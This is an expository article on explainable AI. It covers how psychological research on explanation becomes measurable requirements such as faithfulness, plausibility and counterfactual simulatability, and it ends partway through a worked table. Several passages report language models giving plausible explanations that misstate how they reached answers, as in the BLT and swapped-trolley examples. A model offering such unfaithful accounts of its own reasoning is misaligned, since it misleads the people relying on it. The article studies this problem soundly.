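# Turning psychological accounts of explanation into requirements for machine learning models

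## What it means to require something of a model's explanations

Explainable artificial intelligence is the field that tries to tell people why a machine learning model produced a particular output. In one line of work, researchers take a psychological finding about how people explain things to one another, or about how they use explanations, and write it as a mathematical definition. They then measure how often the explanations of current models satisfy the definition, and retrain the models that do badly. A requirement on a model's explanations is a property stated precisely enough to be measured and trained for in this way.

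*Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard illustration. Someone asks a large language model (a program that has learned from a great deal of text to write replies to prompts) whether sparrows can fly. It answers "yes" and explains that all birds can fly. When asked whether penguins can fly, the same model answers "no". Both answers are correct, but the explanation is misleading, because a reader who relied on it, and who knows that penguins are birds, would have expected a second "yes". That reader, called the explainee in the literature, now has a faulty mental model, a wrong picture of how the system works and therefore of what it will do next.

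The same pattern appears where more is at stake. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, a moral dilemma in which a car will kill four men if it stays on course and four women if it swerves. The model chose to stay on course and explained that, since the numbers were equal, it would follow a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve and kill the men. An explainee who believed the stated principle would have predicted that the model would stay on course again, and all five language models used as readers made that prediction.

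An explanation should let its reader predict what the model will do on related inputs, a requirement that catches both failures. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) call this property counterfactual simulatability in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* "Counterfactual" refers to the related inputs, such as the penguin question.

### What counts as an explanation

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question. He distinguishes this answer from the mental process of finding causes, which produces it, and from the social process in which an explainer conveys it to an explainee. Requirements usually apply to the answer, since that is the part a researcher can collect and score, but their purpose lies in the social process. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, use the word more broadly, for the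 many ways of exchanging information about how a model functions or the grounds for one of its decisions.

It matters whether an explanation answers a question about the world or about the model. A good answer to "Why can sparrows fly?" would mention wings, but wings may have nothing to do with why a model answered "yes" when asked whether sparrows can fly. Miller similarly distinguishes explanation from justification, which shows that a decision is a good one but need not describe how anyone reached it. Language models are well placed to produce justifications because, as Chen, Zhong and colleagues point out, their training teaches them to imitate people explaining human decisions. These justifications may not describe how the model reached its own decision.

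One form of explanation is a saliency map, a picture or list showing which parts of an input most influenced the output. For text, it is usually a set of highlighted words. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes several ways to compute one. A program can delete or mask each word in turn and record how much the output changes. It can use gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the numbers that represent each word. Or it can fit a much simpler model to the complicated model's behaviour near the input and use the simple model's weights. For the sparrow question, a map might put most of the weight on "sparrows" and "fly". That map could be quite accurate and still not help the reader predict the answer about penguins, because a word's weight doesn't show how the output would change if another word replaced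 it. Mittelstadt and colleagues criticise the simplified models behind many such methods more broadly, arguing that they are at best reliable near the case being explained and are misleading about the model as a whole.

Language models can also explain their answers in words, which researchers call self-explanation. In a post-hoc explanation, the model answers first and explains afterwards. (Mittelstadt and colleagues use "post-hoc" more broadly, to include saliency maps.) In a chain of thought, the model writes out its reasoning first, then produces an answer that depends on both the question and the reasoning. Chen, Zhong and colleagues conjectured that the order would matter, since text that precedes the answer could have influenced it, but their measurements gave this little support.

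### Faithfulness, plausibility and simulatability

People who call an explanation good may have quite different virtues in mind. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give the usual definitions of two of them. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning process that actually produced the output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people; Chen, Zhong and colleagues tie it to factual correctness and logical coherence. Simulatability, finally, is how well people can predict the model's outputs from its explanations. (The word has an older and stricter sense, which Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, trace to Zachary Lipton: a model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole of its decision process.)

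An explanation can be faithful to a model without helping a person predict the model's answers. As an extreme case, suppose that the reply to "Why did you answer 'yes'?" were a printout of the model's weights, the numbers set by training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The printout would be perfectly faithful, because loading the numbers into a computer would reproduce the model and all its answers, including the one about penguins. But no person could predict those answers by reading the printout.

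Chen, Zhong and colleagues, who use this case, count an explanation as faithful if some predictor, which may be another opaque program, can recover the model's outputs from it. Simulatability is then the special case in which the predictor has to be a person. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) takes the same view but uses language models in place of people. Mayne and colleagues go further and make prediction the test of faithfulness itself, so that a faithful explanation is one that should help an observer predict behaviour on related inputs. The printout fails that test if the observer cannot read it. The disagreement is partly about what "faithful" means, but it also affects what anyone can conclude from a good score.

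An explanation can support correct predictions and still misdescribe the process that produced the model's answers. Suppose a model has memorised a separate answer for each species, but its explanation is the rule that birds fly unless their wings are too small for their weight. Readers who apply the rule might predict nearly every answer, although the model never used it. Inferring matching reasoning from matching outputs requires a further premise, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg found that the research they reviewed relied on this premise, mostly without stating it. They set it out so that others could argue about it, and did not defend it. A simulatability score is therefore direct evidence of how well readers can predict a model's outputs, but only indirect evidence of how the model produces them.

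Plausibility is distinct from both. Chen, Zhong and colleagues asked GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, whether it is hard to get a BLT, a type of bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. It answered "yes", and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country, that people there do not commonly eat pork, and that bacon is pork. The explanation is coherent and its background facts are right. Yet GPT-4 answered "no" when asked whether pork belly is hard to find in the same city. A careful reader may distrust "All birds can fly" because it is false, but the Casablanca explanation contains no such error to alert the reader. Jacovi and Goldberg regard an explanation that is plausible but does not reflect the model's reasoning as possibly the worst kind. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing account that the judge wrongly takes to be the model's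 reasoning.

Miller allows that persuasion could sometimes matter more than conveying the true cause, if the goal of an explanation is to win a person's trust. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) rejects this idea, treating plausibility as an incentive of the explainer and its pursuit in AI explanations as an ethical issue. The second position fits the bird example better, because a more persuasive defence of "all birds can fly" would only have made the reader surer of the wrong prediction.

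Asking people whether an explanation seems good measures only its plausibility, so it cannot test a requirement of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that people who could judge faithfulness would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Explanations that help people at a task are not necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a saliency map that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model, even though the map shows nothing true about how the model works.

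### From a finding about people to a retrained model

The work starts with choosing a psychological notion. The one behind the bird example is old. Miller reports the psychologist Fritz Heider's view that people look for explanations to build a stable model of someone or something, which they can then use for prediction and control. Other notions lead to other requirements. For instance, if people want to know why one thing happened rather than another, a definition might require an explanation to address the alternative they had in mind.

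The definition then has to specify which related questions count and who makes the predictions, since the plain sentence leaves both open. Some questions will also be ones the explanation doesn't help answer. In an example from Chen, Zhong and colleagues, "omnivores can eat meat" implies nothing about whether pigs can use chopsticks, and it would be odd to mark the explanation down for that. Once these points are settled, the test is mechanical. Researchers collect questions about penguins, ostriches and eagles, show a reader the sparrow explanation, record what the reader expects the model to answer, put the questions to the model, and count the matches.

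A model that fails the requirement can come to satisfy it in more than one way. It could stop claiming that all birds can fly, or it could keep the claim and start answering that penguins can fly, which would be consistent but false. Chen, Singh and colleagues retrain models on invented follow-up answers that agree with the first explanation, and their example of such an answer is that penguins can fly because all birds can. In their main experiments, however, average accuracy rose slightly, so the method did not, on the whole, achieve consistency by making answers wrong. Retraining can also produce mistaken explanations. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes retrained models that made confident and specific but often mistaken claims about what would change their behaviour.

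The last step is to check the definition with human readers. Because they are slow and expensive, researchers often use another language model in their place, and a definition that looked sensible may capture something that is relevant to the substitute but not to a person. Chen, Zhong and colleagues therefore keep human predictions as the standard and judge the substitute by how well it agrees with them.

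### Where the demand for evidence came from

Most of the programme came from two 2017 papers. One was Miller's survey, published in a journal in 2019, which drew on more than 250 publications about explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Miller singled out four findings that he thought most AI researchers did not know: people explain why one event happened instead of another; they select one or two causes from many; they find causes more satisfying than probabilities; and they fit what they say to the listener's beliefs.

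In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) treated the problem as one of measurement. They defined interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human, and criticized researchers for largely judging it on the principle of "you'll know it when you see it". They saw some value in this approach, because the prevailing notions of interpretability seemed reasonable to people, and people are the right judges. But impressions are not enough to determine, for example, whether a model that uses few features of its input is more interpretable than one that relies on few typical examples.

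Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed three kinds of evaluation. Researchers can study real users doing their real task, such as doctors making diagnoses; give ordinary people a simplified task; or score explanations without people, using a formal definition as a proxy for quality. One simplified task is forward simulation, in which a person sees an explanation and an input and predicts the output. In another, which they call counterfactual simulation, the person says what would need to change for the model to give a different output. Chen, Zhong and colleagues later used nearly the same name for predicting the output on an input that has already changed. A requirement in the sense used here belongs with the formal proxies. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider these most appropriate once experiments with people have validated them, though there may be exceptions when a method is immature or human experiments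 would be unethical.

Much of the field did not meet that condition. Miller charged that most work on explainable AI relied only on the researchers' own intuition of what a good explanation is. Some evidence for this comes from *Explainable AI*, in which Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) went through the reading list of a workshop on the subject and judged 17 of the papers to be on topic. Eleven of these cited no relevant research on explanation from the social sciences, four cited some without building on it, one derived its method from such research, and one was unclear. Of the 14 that had a method to evaluate, four used data from studies of human behaviour. They described their scan as only illustrative.

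In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched 18,254 papers on explainable AI and identified 128, or 0.7%, that had tested explanations with people. But they read only the 253 papers whose titles or abstracts contained phrases such as "user evaluation", so they counted any paper that described its study in other terms as having none. They also cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five had evaluated with users. The true share is probably well above 0.7%, but by either figure most papers included no such test. Suh and colleagues add that some researchers who reported no test treated it as obvious that an explanation would be clear if it was short or in natural language.

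Jacovi and Goldberg observed that, without a standard definition, researchers devised tests for whatever properties they believed a good explanation should have. These tests were often specific to one paper and inconsistent with those in others. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) repeated the call for rigour the same year, after several approaches had turned out to have technical shortcomings. Sparsity is a typical example of an intuitive property turned into a formula. Researchers count the features a model uses and call a model with fewer of them more interpretable. The count is exact, but whether a lower count helps anyone understand the model is a claim about people. Psychologists have found that people prefer explanations that cite few causes, which offers sparsity some support, but a feature with a weight on it need not be a cause that any reader would recognise.

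The complaint applies more strongly to some properties than to others. Some researchers ask that a saliency map should barely change when the input barely changes. They can defend this as a condition of faithfulness, since a model that processes two similar inputs in similar ways should have similar explanations for them. That is a claim about the model, and Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in testing it. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg did not want a human experiment in every paper. They praised one team that had ignored the social science literature but run its own experiments on how people evaluate explanations. Evidence about explainees is indispensable when a requirement is meant to make explanations clearer or more useful to them, and a researcher's own sense of clarity is a poor substitute. Sokol and Flach argue that what an explanation conveys depends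 on the recipient's background knowledge. The people who build a model know far more about it than most of those who have to rely on it.

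## Choosing a notion of explanation that the psychology supports

A researcher can base a requirement on any of several psychological notions of explanation: mental models, contrast, the selection of a few causes, simplicity and coherence. Experiments support each in some form, but they measure different things. Some record what people say when they have to explain something. Others record which explanations people prefer, or test whether an explanation helps its recipient understand or predict.

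If a requirement is meant to help the people who receive explanations, only evidence that explanations help people understand or predict supports it directly. Evidence about which explanations people give or prefer is less direct, because people may explain things out of habit and can prefer explanations that misinform them.

### Mental models and the illusion of explanatory depth

The psychologists Philip Johnson-Laird and Dedre Gentner did much to develop the idea that people reason by running mental models. Miller describes an experiment by Tobias Gerstenberg and colleagues in which people did something similar. Participants watched two balls collide, after which one went through a gate, just missed it or missed it by a long way. They had to say what would have happened without the collision. Eye tracking showed their gaze following the path that the ball would have taken, so they were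 simulating an event that never occurred. A reader who predicts a language model's answer to a new question has to do much the same, but the reader's task is harder because everyone has long experience of moving objects and few people have a comparable picture of a language model.

A mental model can also be much sketchier than its owner believes. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed this in a series of experiments, and *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure. Participants rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote a step-by-step account of how four of the items work, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again. They rated their understanding lower after writing their accounts than before. The overestimate was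 larger for mechanisms than for facts such as national capitals, for film plots, or for procedures such as cooking pasta. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth.

One possible cause is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to pair a phone with a wireless speaker. That person wants instructions, not an account of short-range radio waves. Similarly, a regular user of a language model may know which prompts get good results and mistake this for knowing how the model produces them.

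The illusion makes it unreliable to evaluate explanations by asking people whether they understood. According to *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, people seem particularly prone to overestimate their understanding when someone explains something to them, as in an online video. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that trust in an authority could worsen the illusion, because people may mistake a trusted source's shallow explanation for a deep one. A high rating for "I understand how this model works" may therefore reflect real understanding, the illusion, or both. Rozenblit and Keil's participants lowered their ratings once they had to use their knowledge, so a test of machine explanations needs a task that makes people use what they learned.

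### Contrast

The philosopher Peter Lipton and the psychologist Denis Hilton are two of the main sources for the idea that a why-question implies an alternative, which Miller calls a foil. Miller imagines a program that sorts pictures of spiders, beetles, bees and flies. If a user asks why it labelled a picture "spider" instead of "beetle", a good answer is that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. If the user asks why it labelled another picture "bee" instead of "fly", both have six legs, so the answer should mention that bees have four wings and flies have two. An ordinary saliency map for the label "bee" would highlight the same regions whichever alternative the user had in mind.

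The foil is often the normal course of events. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, discuss a forest fire that starts when someone drops a lit match. The fire also needed oxygen, but nobody would ordinarily say that oxygen caused it, because oxygen is always there. If people somewhere struck matches all the time, and a fire started only on the rare occasions when oxygen was present, oxygen would be the natural cause to mention. The chemistry is the same in both cases, but people compare the fire with a different normal course of events.

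Gerstenberg's eye-tracking experiment supports the claim that people think about what would otherwise have happened when they judge causes. It gives weaker support for requiring a model's explanations to be contrastive, because it did not compare people who received an explanation that addressed their foil with people who received a plain list of causes.

### Selecting a few causes

Almost every event has more causes than anyone would want to hear about. Germund Hesslow called the question of how people choose among them the problem of causal selection. A common answer is that they choose whatever was abnormal. In a story that Icard and colleagues recount, a university department lets its administrative assistants take pens from the receptionist's desk but expects professors to buy their own. An assistant and a professor each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left to write down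 an important message. People tend to say that the professor caused the problem. They are less inclined to say so when professors are allowed to take pens too.

Icard and colleagues showed that this preference reverses in some situations. After exclusions, 426 people had each read one of four short stories about two characters, Billy and Suzy. In one story, both walk into an office with a motion detector and the detector goes off. Some participants read that Billy was supposed to be there, and others that he wasn't supposed to be. In some versions the detector needed two people in the room to go off, and in others one was enough. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that Billy caused the outcome.

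When the outcome needed both characters, Billy's average rating was 5.61 if he had broken a rule and 3.37 if he had not. When either character alone would have been enough, his rating was lower if he had broken the rule (3.25) than if he had not (4.18). A second experiment, with 370 people, replaced broken rules with statistically unusual events. The unusual event scored higher when the outcome needed both causes (5.58 against 4.58) and lower when either was enough (3.89 against 4.67).

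Blame doesn't easily explain the reversal, since a rule-breaker should look more blameworthy in both cases. Gerstenberg and Icard (2020), in *Expectations affect physical causation judgments*, found the same patterns with animations of physical objects, where there was nobody to blame. Because of the reversal, a requirement to "cite the most unusual cause" is too crude. It would match people's judgements when several causes were needed together, but contradict them when any one cause was sufficient.

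These ratings still concern what people regard as a cause. *Inference From Explanation* (Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg) examines what listeners infer from an explanation. Suppose Suzy has to pass both anatomy and physiology to get into medical school, and you know she is good at one and bad at the other, but not which. If she says "I got into med school because I passed anatomy!", most people would guess that anatomy was her weak subject, although she hasn't said so.

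In the first experiment, 154 people chose an explanation for either an animation of colliding balls or the motion-detector story. When both causes were necessary for the outcome, 89% cited the abnormal one, compared with 32% when either was enough. They then read a fictional participant's explanation and had to work out which of two scenes that participant had seen. They inferred that the cited cause was abnormal when both causes were necessary and normal when either was enough, though with less confidence in the second case. In a second experiment, people who knew whether the cited cause was normal could infer whether both causes had been necessary.

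This is evidence that a well-chosen cause benefits the listener, who can infer more from it than the words state. But the benefit depends on the speaker and listener choosing causes in the same way, because participants mostly interpreted an explanation by what they would have said themselves. If a program cites whichever feature has the largest weight, a reader who assumes that it selects causes as people do may wrongly infer that the feature was unusual.

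### Simplicity and coherence

Paul Thagard's Theory of Explanatory Coherence holds, roughly, that people accept the explanation that best fits with the evidence and their other beliefs. It predicts that they will favour explanations that need fewer assumptions. Stephen Read and Amy Marcus-Newhall tested this in 1993 with stories such as one about Cheryl, who has been tired, has gained weight and has had an upset stomach. Pregnancy alone could explain all three symptoms. The alternative explanation was that she had mononucleosis, had stopped exercising and had a virus. Participants rated the pregnancy explanation significantly higher, whether they judged how good or how probable it was.

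Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, pointed out that this result does not isolate simplicity. Three separate misfortunes are less likely to happen together than one is to happen, so participants might have cared only about probability. Indeed, when Read and Marcus-Newhall asked people how likely each component was, the product of the estimates for the three-part explanation was lower than the estimate for pregnancy in every story.

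Lombrozo used invented diseases to separate the effect of simplicity from that of probability. An alien called Treda has sore minttels and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome causes both symptoms, Morad's disease causes only sore minttels, and a Humel infection causes only purple spots. With no information about how common the diseases were, 96% of participants found Tritchet's syndrome the most satisfying explanation. Then, in an experiment with 144 students, Lombrozo told each participant how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease, and varied the numbers so that having both Morad's disease and a Humel infection ranged from much less to much more probable than having Tritchet's syndrome.

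People took the frequencies into account, but not enough. When the pair of diseases was twice as probable as the single disease, 67% still chose the single disease, and when the pair was ten times as probable, 39% did. As a group, they behaved as though the odds favoured the simple explanation by about four to one before they considered the frequencies. Difficulty with arithmetic does not seem to explain this, because 69% solved a problem that required the same calculation, and they were not significantly more likely than the others to choose the pair.

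Another experiment suggests that the preference for simple explanations does some harm by distorting people's estimates of how common a disease is. In it, 108 students watched slides showing which of 75 aliens tested positive for each disease, instead of reading the numbers. They chose an explanation for Treda's symptoms and then estimated how common the diseases were. About 7% of the aliens had the single disease. When the pair was twice as probable, students who had chosen the pair estimated 8% on average, while those who had chosen the single disease estimated 19%. When the pair was ten times as probable, the estimates were 10% and 29%. The second difference was not significant alone, but the effect across both conditions was. Because participants picked their own explanations, poor estimates could in principle have led to the choice. Lombrozo thinks it more likely that the choice distorted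 the estimates, because the error appeared only where the simple explanation was improbable, and only for the disease in that explanation.

The preference for the simple explanation largely disappeared when Lombrozo removed the need to calculate. In one condition, the pair of diseases was one and a half times as probable as the single disease, but 61% of participants chose the single disease. Only 17% did when they also read how many aliens had both diseases. Asking for the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one, without giving that number, led 46% to choose the single disease, which was not a significant change from 61%. People seem to fall back on simplicity when they are unsure of the probabilities. This is often sensible. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) note that people may assume diseases are rare, in which case one disease is more likely than two.

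But people carry the rule of thumb too far. In *Inside Ockham's Razor*, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo told 291 adults about museum clocks that run slow and skip hours. Misplaced spring-plugs cause both faults, worn gears cause only the first, and a winding malfunction causes only the second. In one version, each cause is present in 80% of clocks. The options listed absent causes as well as present ones, so the simple explanation was "misplaced spring-plugs (not worn gears or a winding malfunction)". If the causes are independent, the simple explanation has a prior probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 3.2%, and the complex one has a prior probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 12.8%. Both guarantee the faults, so the complex explanation is four times as probable. Participants who judged which explanation had caused the faults still favoured the simple one, by 1.13 points on a scale from −5 to 5. They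 seem to have paid too little attention to the absent causes, and the bias shrank when Vrantsidis and Lombrozo made those causes matter to the outcome.

If a developer trained a model to produce the explanations that people find most satisfying, the model would often do better by naming only one factor when two had combined to produce an output. Its users would then overrate that factor. A simplicity requirement needs some other protection against this.

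### Four formal models against human judgements

Computer scientists wrote formulas for good explanations long before the current interest in language models. They worked with Bayesian networks, diagrams of causes and effects in which each variable's probability depends on its direct causes. Given an observation, a program searches for the values of the other variables that best explain it. Researchers usually defended a formula by showing that its answers agreed with their own intuitions, but different groups' intuitions conflicted.

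Pacer, Williams and colleagues (2013) tested four of these formulas in *Evaluating computational models of explanation using human judgments*. Below, *h* stands for a candidate explanation and *o* for the observation.

The Most Probable Explanation is the explanation *h* with the highest posterior probability, p(*h* | *o*), which is its probability given the observations *o*. Each candidate must specify the state of every unobserved variable.

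Explanation Tree also ranks candidate explanations by posterior probability, but it builds them one variable at a time. At each step it adds the variable that gives the most information about the remaining unknowns, and it stops when another variable would add too little information or make the explanation too improbable.

Most Relevant Explanation scores an explanation *h* by how strongly it predicts the observation *o* compared with its rivals. The score is p(*o* | *h*) divided by the sum of the same quantity for all the other candidates, which may specify any number of variables.

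Causal Explanation Tree also builds candidates step by step, but at each step it adds the variable with the most causal influence on the observation being explained. It then scores each candidate by how much intervening to make its causes hold would raise the probability of that observation.

Pacer and colleagues used two networks for which the formulas give different results, and turned each into stories about alien diseases or lake ecology. In the smaller network, an alien's disease depends on a genetic risk factor and on whether the alien has been vaccinated. The other has the structure of a four-gate electrical circuit, in which current gets through if gate A fails, or if gate B fails together with C or D. In the disease version, disease A produces a fever on its own, and disease B produces one in combination with C or D.

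In the first experiment, participants saw the causal structure and the frequencies and wrote down the single best explanation for an observed effect. Pacer and colleagues recruited 188 people and analysed the answers of the 109 who passed simple reading checks. In the second, 165 people used sliders to rate ready-made explanations, thirteen for the circuit and six for the vaccine network. For the written answers, Pacer and colleagues correlated each formula's ranking of the explanations with how often people gave them. For the ratings, they compared each formula's top choice with the participant's, then their top two choices, and so on down the list, and added up the overlaps.

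| Formula | Written answers, vaccine (correlation) | Written answers, circuit (correlation) | Ratings, vaccine (overlap) | Ratings, circuit (overlap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most Probable Explanation | 0.32 | −0.06 | 2.64 | 5.26 |
| Explanation Tree | 0.17 | 0.08 | 2.55 | 4.99 |
| Most Relevant Explanation | 0.83 | 0.20 | 2.96 | 5.43 |
| Causal Explanation Tree | 0.93 | 0.22 | 3.00 | 5.60 |
| Random order, on average | 0 | 0 | 2.53 | 4.85 |
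| Perfect match | 1 | 1 | 3.50 | 7.00 |

Causal Explanation Tree and Most Relevant Explanation came first and second in every column. Their lead is clearest for the written answers about the vaccine, where 73% of participants wrote that the alien had the risk factor and had not had the vaccine. For the circuit, neither correlation quite reached statistical significance. The figures for random order follow from the scoring rule if there are no ties. In the ratings, Explanation Tree hardly improved on random order, and even the best formula closed only about half of the gap between random order and a perfect match for the vaccine, and about a third for the circuit. No single ranking could have matched every participant, because they disagreed with one another.

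Posterior probability did badly partly because it rewards a candidate for being common as well as for accounting for the observation. Given that there was a forest fire, it is practically certain that there was oxygen, so "there was oxygen" has a higher posterior probability than any claim about a match. It is still a poor explanation, because it would have been just as true on a day without a fire. The two more successful formulas avoid this problem by measuring how much difference a candidate makes to the observation. Most Probable Explanation also has to state the condition of every gate in the circuit, including gates that had nothing to do with the output, while Explanation Tree can add a variable that is informative about other unknowns but irrelevant to the observation. Pacer and colleagues considered whether people might have trouble thinking of the most probable explanations. The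 second experiment counts against this, since participants were shown the explanations and the same two formulas still did best.

Probability still matters to some extent. Causal Explanation Tree ignores how common the causes are, so it gave the same score to all 38 explanations that were sufficient to produce the circuit's output. Simplicity does not solve this problem. For the circuit, 40% of participants wrote that A was responsible and 43% wrote B and C, although B and C together were less probable and more complicated than A. A method that grows a single tree cannot reach both answers, because putting A or B at the root rules out the other. When Pacer and colleagues limited Causal Explanation Tree to the explanations that its own tree could reach, its correlation for the circuit fell from 0.22 to 0.06.

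This was a much better way to test formulas than relying on the researchers' own intuitions. But both experiments measured how closely a formula reproduces what people say and like, without testing what anyone learned. A formula that fitted Lombrozo's participants perfectly would reproduce their bias towards a single disease.

### Criteria for choosing

A researcher should first check whether the finding holds up when experimenters change the materials. The selection of abnormal causes holds up across stories about rules, stories about unusual events and animations, though the requirement must take account of whether the causes were individually sufficient. The evidence on simplicity is more mixed. Of the eleven earlier papers that Vrantsidis and Lombrozo list, most found a preference for simple explanations, but one found a preference for complex ones and several had results that varied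 with the participants or the task. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, with 544 adults, found a strong preference for simple explanations when one cause competed with two to explain two independent effects, a modest preference when two causes had to act jointly to produce one effect, and a reversed preference under a third causal structure.

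The choice also depends on whether anyone has shown that the property benefits explainees. For selection, Kirfel and colleagues come closest to showing this, since their listeners inferred more than the explanations stated. For simplicity, Lombrozo's frequency estimates suggest a downside. The notion of a mental model has an advantage here, because the natural way to test someone's mental model is to ask for predictions, and predicting correctly is itself a benefit. The test therefore doesn't have to assume that what people like also helps them.

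A notion of explanation also needs a counterpart that researchers can measure in a machine learning model. In the psychology experiments, the experimenters decided what the causes were and which of them were normal, but researchers are not given such a list for a neural network. Even counting causes is not straightforward. *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* distinguishes the total number of causes in an explanation from the number that nothing else in the explanation accounts for, and people preferred explanations with fewer causes of the second kind. The number of features that a model uses corresponds to neither. A foil is easier to identify, because it can be another output that the model might have given. A prediction is the easiest to measure, because researchers only have to run the model and check whether the reader was right.

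Finally, the notion should suit the explanation's purpose. Someone who has been refused a bank loan wants to know why the answer was "no" rather than "yes". An explanation that addresses this contrast may be enough, even if it gives little information about how the model treats other applicants. Someone deciding when to rely on a model needs to anticipate its behaviour across many cases, so the obvious requirement is that the explanation helps them predict that behaviour accurately. Simplicity can then be used to choose between two explanations that support prediction equally well.

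## Defining a good explanation as one that lets people predict the model

Chen, Zhong and colleagues measure a reader's mental model by treating it as a function, *h*. The model under study, *M*, takes an input *x*, such as "Can sparrows fly?", and produces an output and an explanation. The reader looks at all three and then considers a new input, *x*′. The value *h*(*x*′) is the answer the reader expects *M* to give. If the explanation was "all birds can fly", *h*("Can penguins fly?") is "yes". If the explanation doesn't help the reader predict the answer, as with "Can salmon swim?", *h*(*x*′) is ⊥, meaning "cannot tell".

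The new input has to differ from the old one because an explanation often reveals the answer it explains. In many earlier tests, readers predicted the model's output on the same input that the explanation described. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) kept that approach but controlled for explanations that leak the output. Asking about other inputs avoids most of the leakage and also suits the way people use explanations, since they don't want to read a new one for every answer. The idea was still new to machine learning in 2020, when *Evaluating Explainable AI* reported no known earlier measurement of counterfactual simulatability for a machine learning model.

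### When an explanation implies an answer

Readers disagree about what they can predict from an explanation. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model answers that a monkey would not outlive a human, and its explanation is that monkeys live for about 20 years and humans for about 80. Some annotators thought they could predict from this how the model would answer "Can turtles outlive sharks?", since it evidently compares lifespans. Others thought they could not, because the explanation gives no lifespan for turtles or sharks.

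To reduce such disagreements, Chen and colleagues ask the reader to judge whether the original question, the answer and the explanation together logically entail an answer to the new question, and to say "cannot tell" if they don't. The reader has to follow the explanation even where it is plainly wrong. In one of their examples, a model's output states that an elephant weighs about one pound, so the reader should expect the model to answer that an elephant cannot defeat a tiger. This is entailment only in an everyday sense, because weight alone doesn't settle who would win a fight. Annotators following this rule still agreed only moderately on factual questions, and less on a task about which of two replies is more helpful.

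Most of these inferences also need a fact that the explanation leaves out. If a model's explanation is that omnivores can use chopsticks, a reader who knows that pigs are omnivores will expect it to answer "yes" when asked whether pigs can. But if the model hasn't learned that pigs are omnivores, it could answer "no" without contradicting its explanation. Chen and colleagues tell readers to fill such gaps with human knowledge, because checking which facts the model has learned would take too long to do for every new question.

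Mayne and colleagues object that this score mixes the faithfulness of an explanation with the model's factual errors. In another of Chen and colleagues' examples, a model says that a two-gram hummingbird would not balance a one-gram pea on a scale, and the new question is whether a pea would balance a dollar bill. A reader may predict the answer wrongly only because the model is mistaken about the weight of a dollar bill. The objection is good if the score is meant to measure faithfulness, but it matters less to someone who relies on the model, because their prediction is wrong whatever the cause. Mayne and colleagues address this problem by keeping the new inputs close to the original, so that the reader needs less outside knowledge.

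### Precision and generality

A researcher collects a set of related inputs and removes those for which the reader said "cannot tell". Call the remaining, predictable inputs *P*, and let |*P*| be how many there are. Simulation precision is the share of these inputs on which the reader was right:

precision = (1 / |*P*|) × Σ **1**[*h*(*x*′) = *M*(*x*′)]

The sum runs over every *x*′ in *P*, and **1**[…] equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false.

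Precision says nothing about how far the explanation reaches. "Muslims do not eat pork" helps with fewer kinds of question than "humans do not eat meat", whether or not either describes the model. Simulation generality captures this reach as one minus the average similarity between two different predictable inputs:

generality = 1 − (1 / (|*P*| × (|*P*| − 1))) × Σ α(*x*′, *x*″)

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different inputs in *P*, and α is a measure of similarity. Chen and colleagues try three measures. BLEU, a score from machine translation, counts shared words and short phrases. Cosine similarity compares the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent each sentence's meaning. Jaccard similarity ignores common words such as "can" and "over", and divides the number of words the two questions share by the number of distinct words across both.

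Suppose a model explains its answer about sparrows with "all birds can fly", and a researcher writes ten further questions. The model's answers to four of them can't be predicted from the explanation: whether bats can fly, whether salmon can swim, whether sparrows eat seeds and whether penguins live in Antarctica. The other six appear below with invented answers. The numbered columns give each question's Jaccard similarity to the questions after it.

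| Question | Reader predicts | Model answers | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Can penguins fly? | yes | no | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2. Can ostriches fly? | yes | no | | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3. Can eagles fly? | yes | yes | | | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 4. Can eagles fly over rivers? | yes | yes | | | | 0.50 | 0 |
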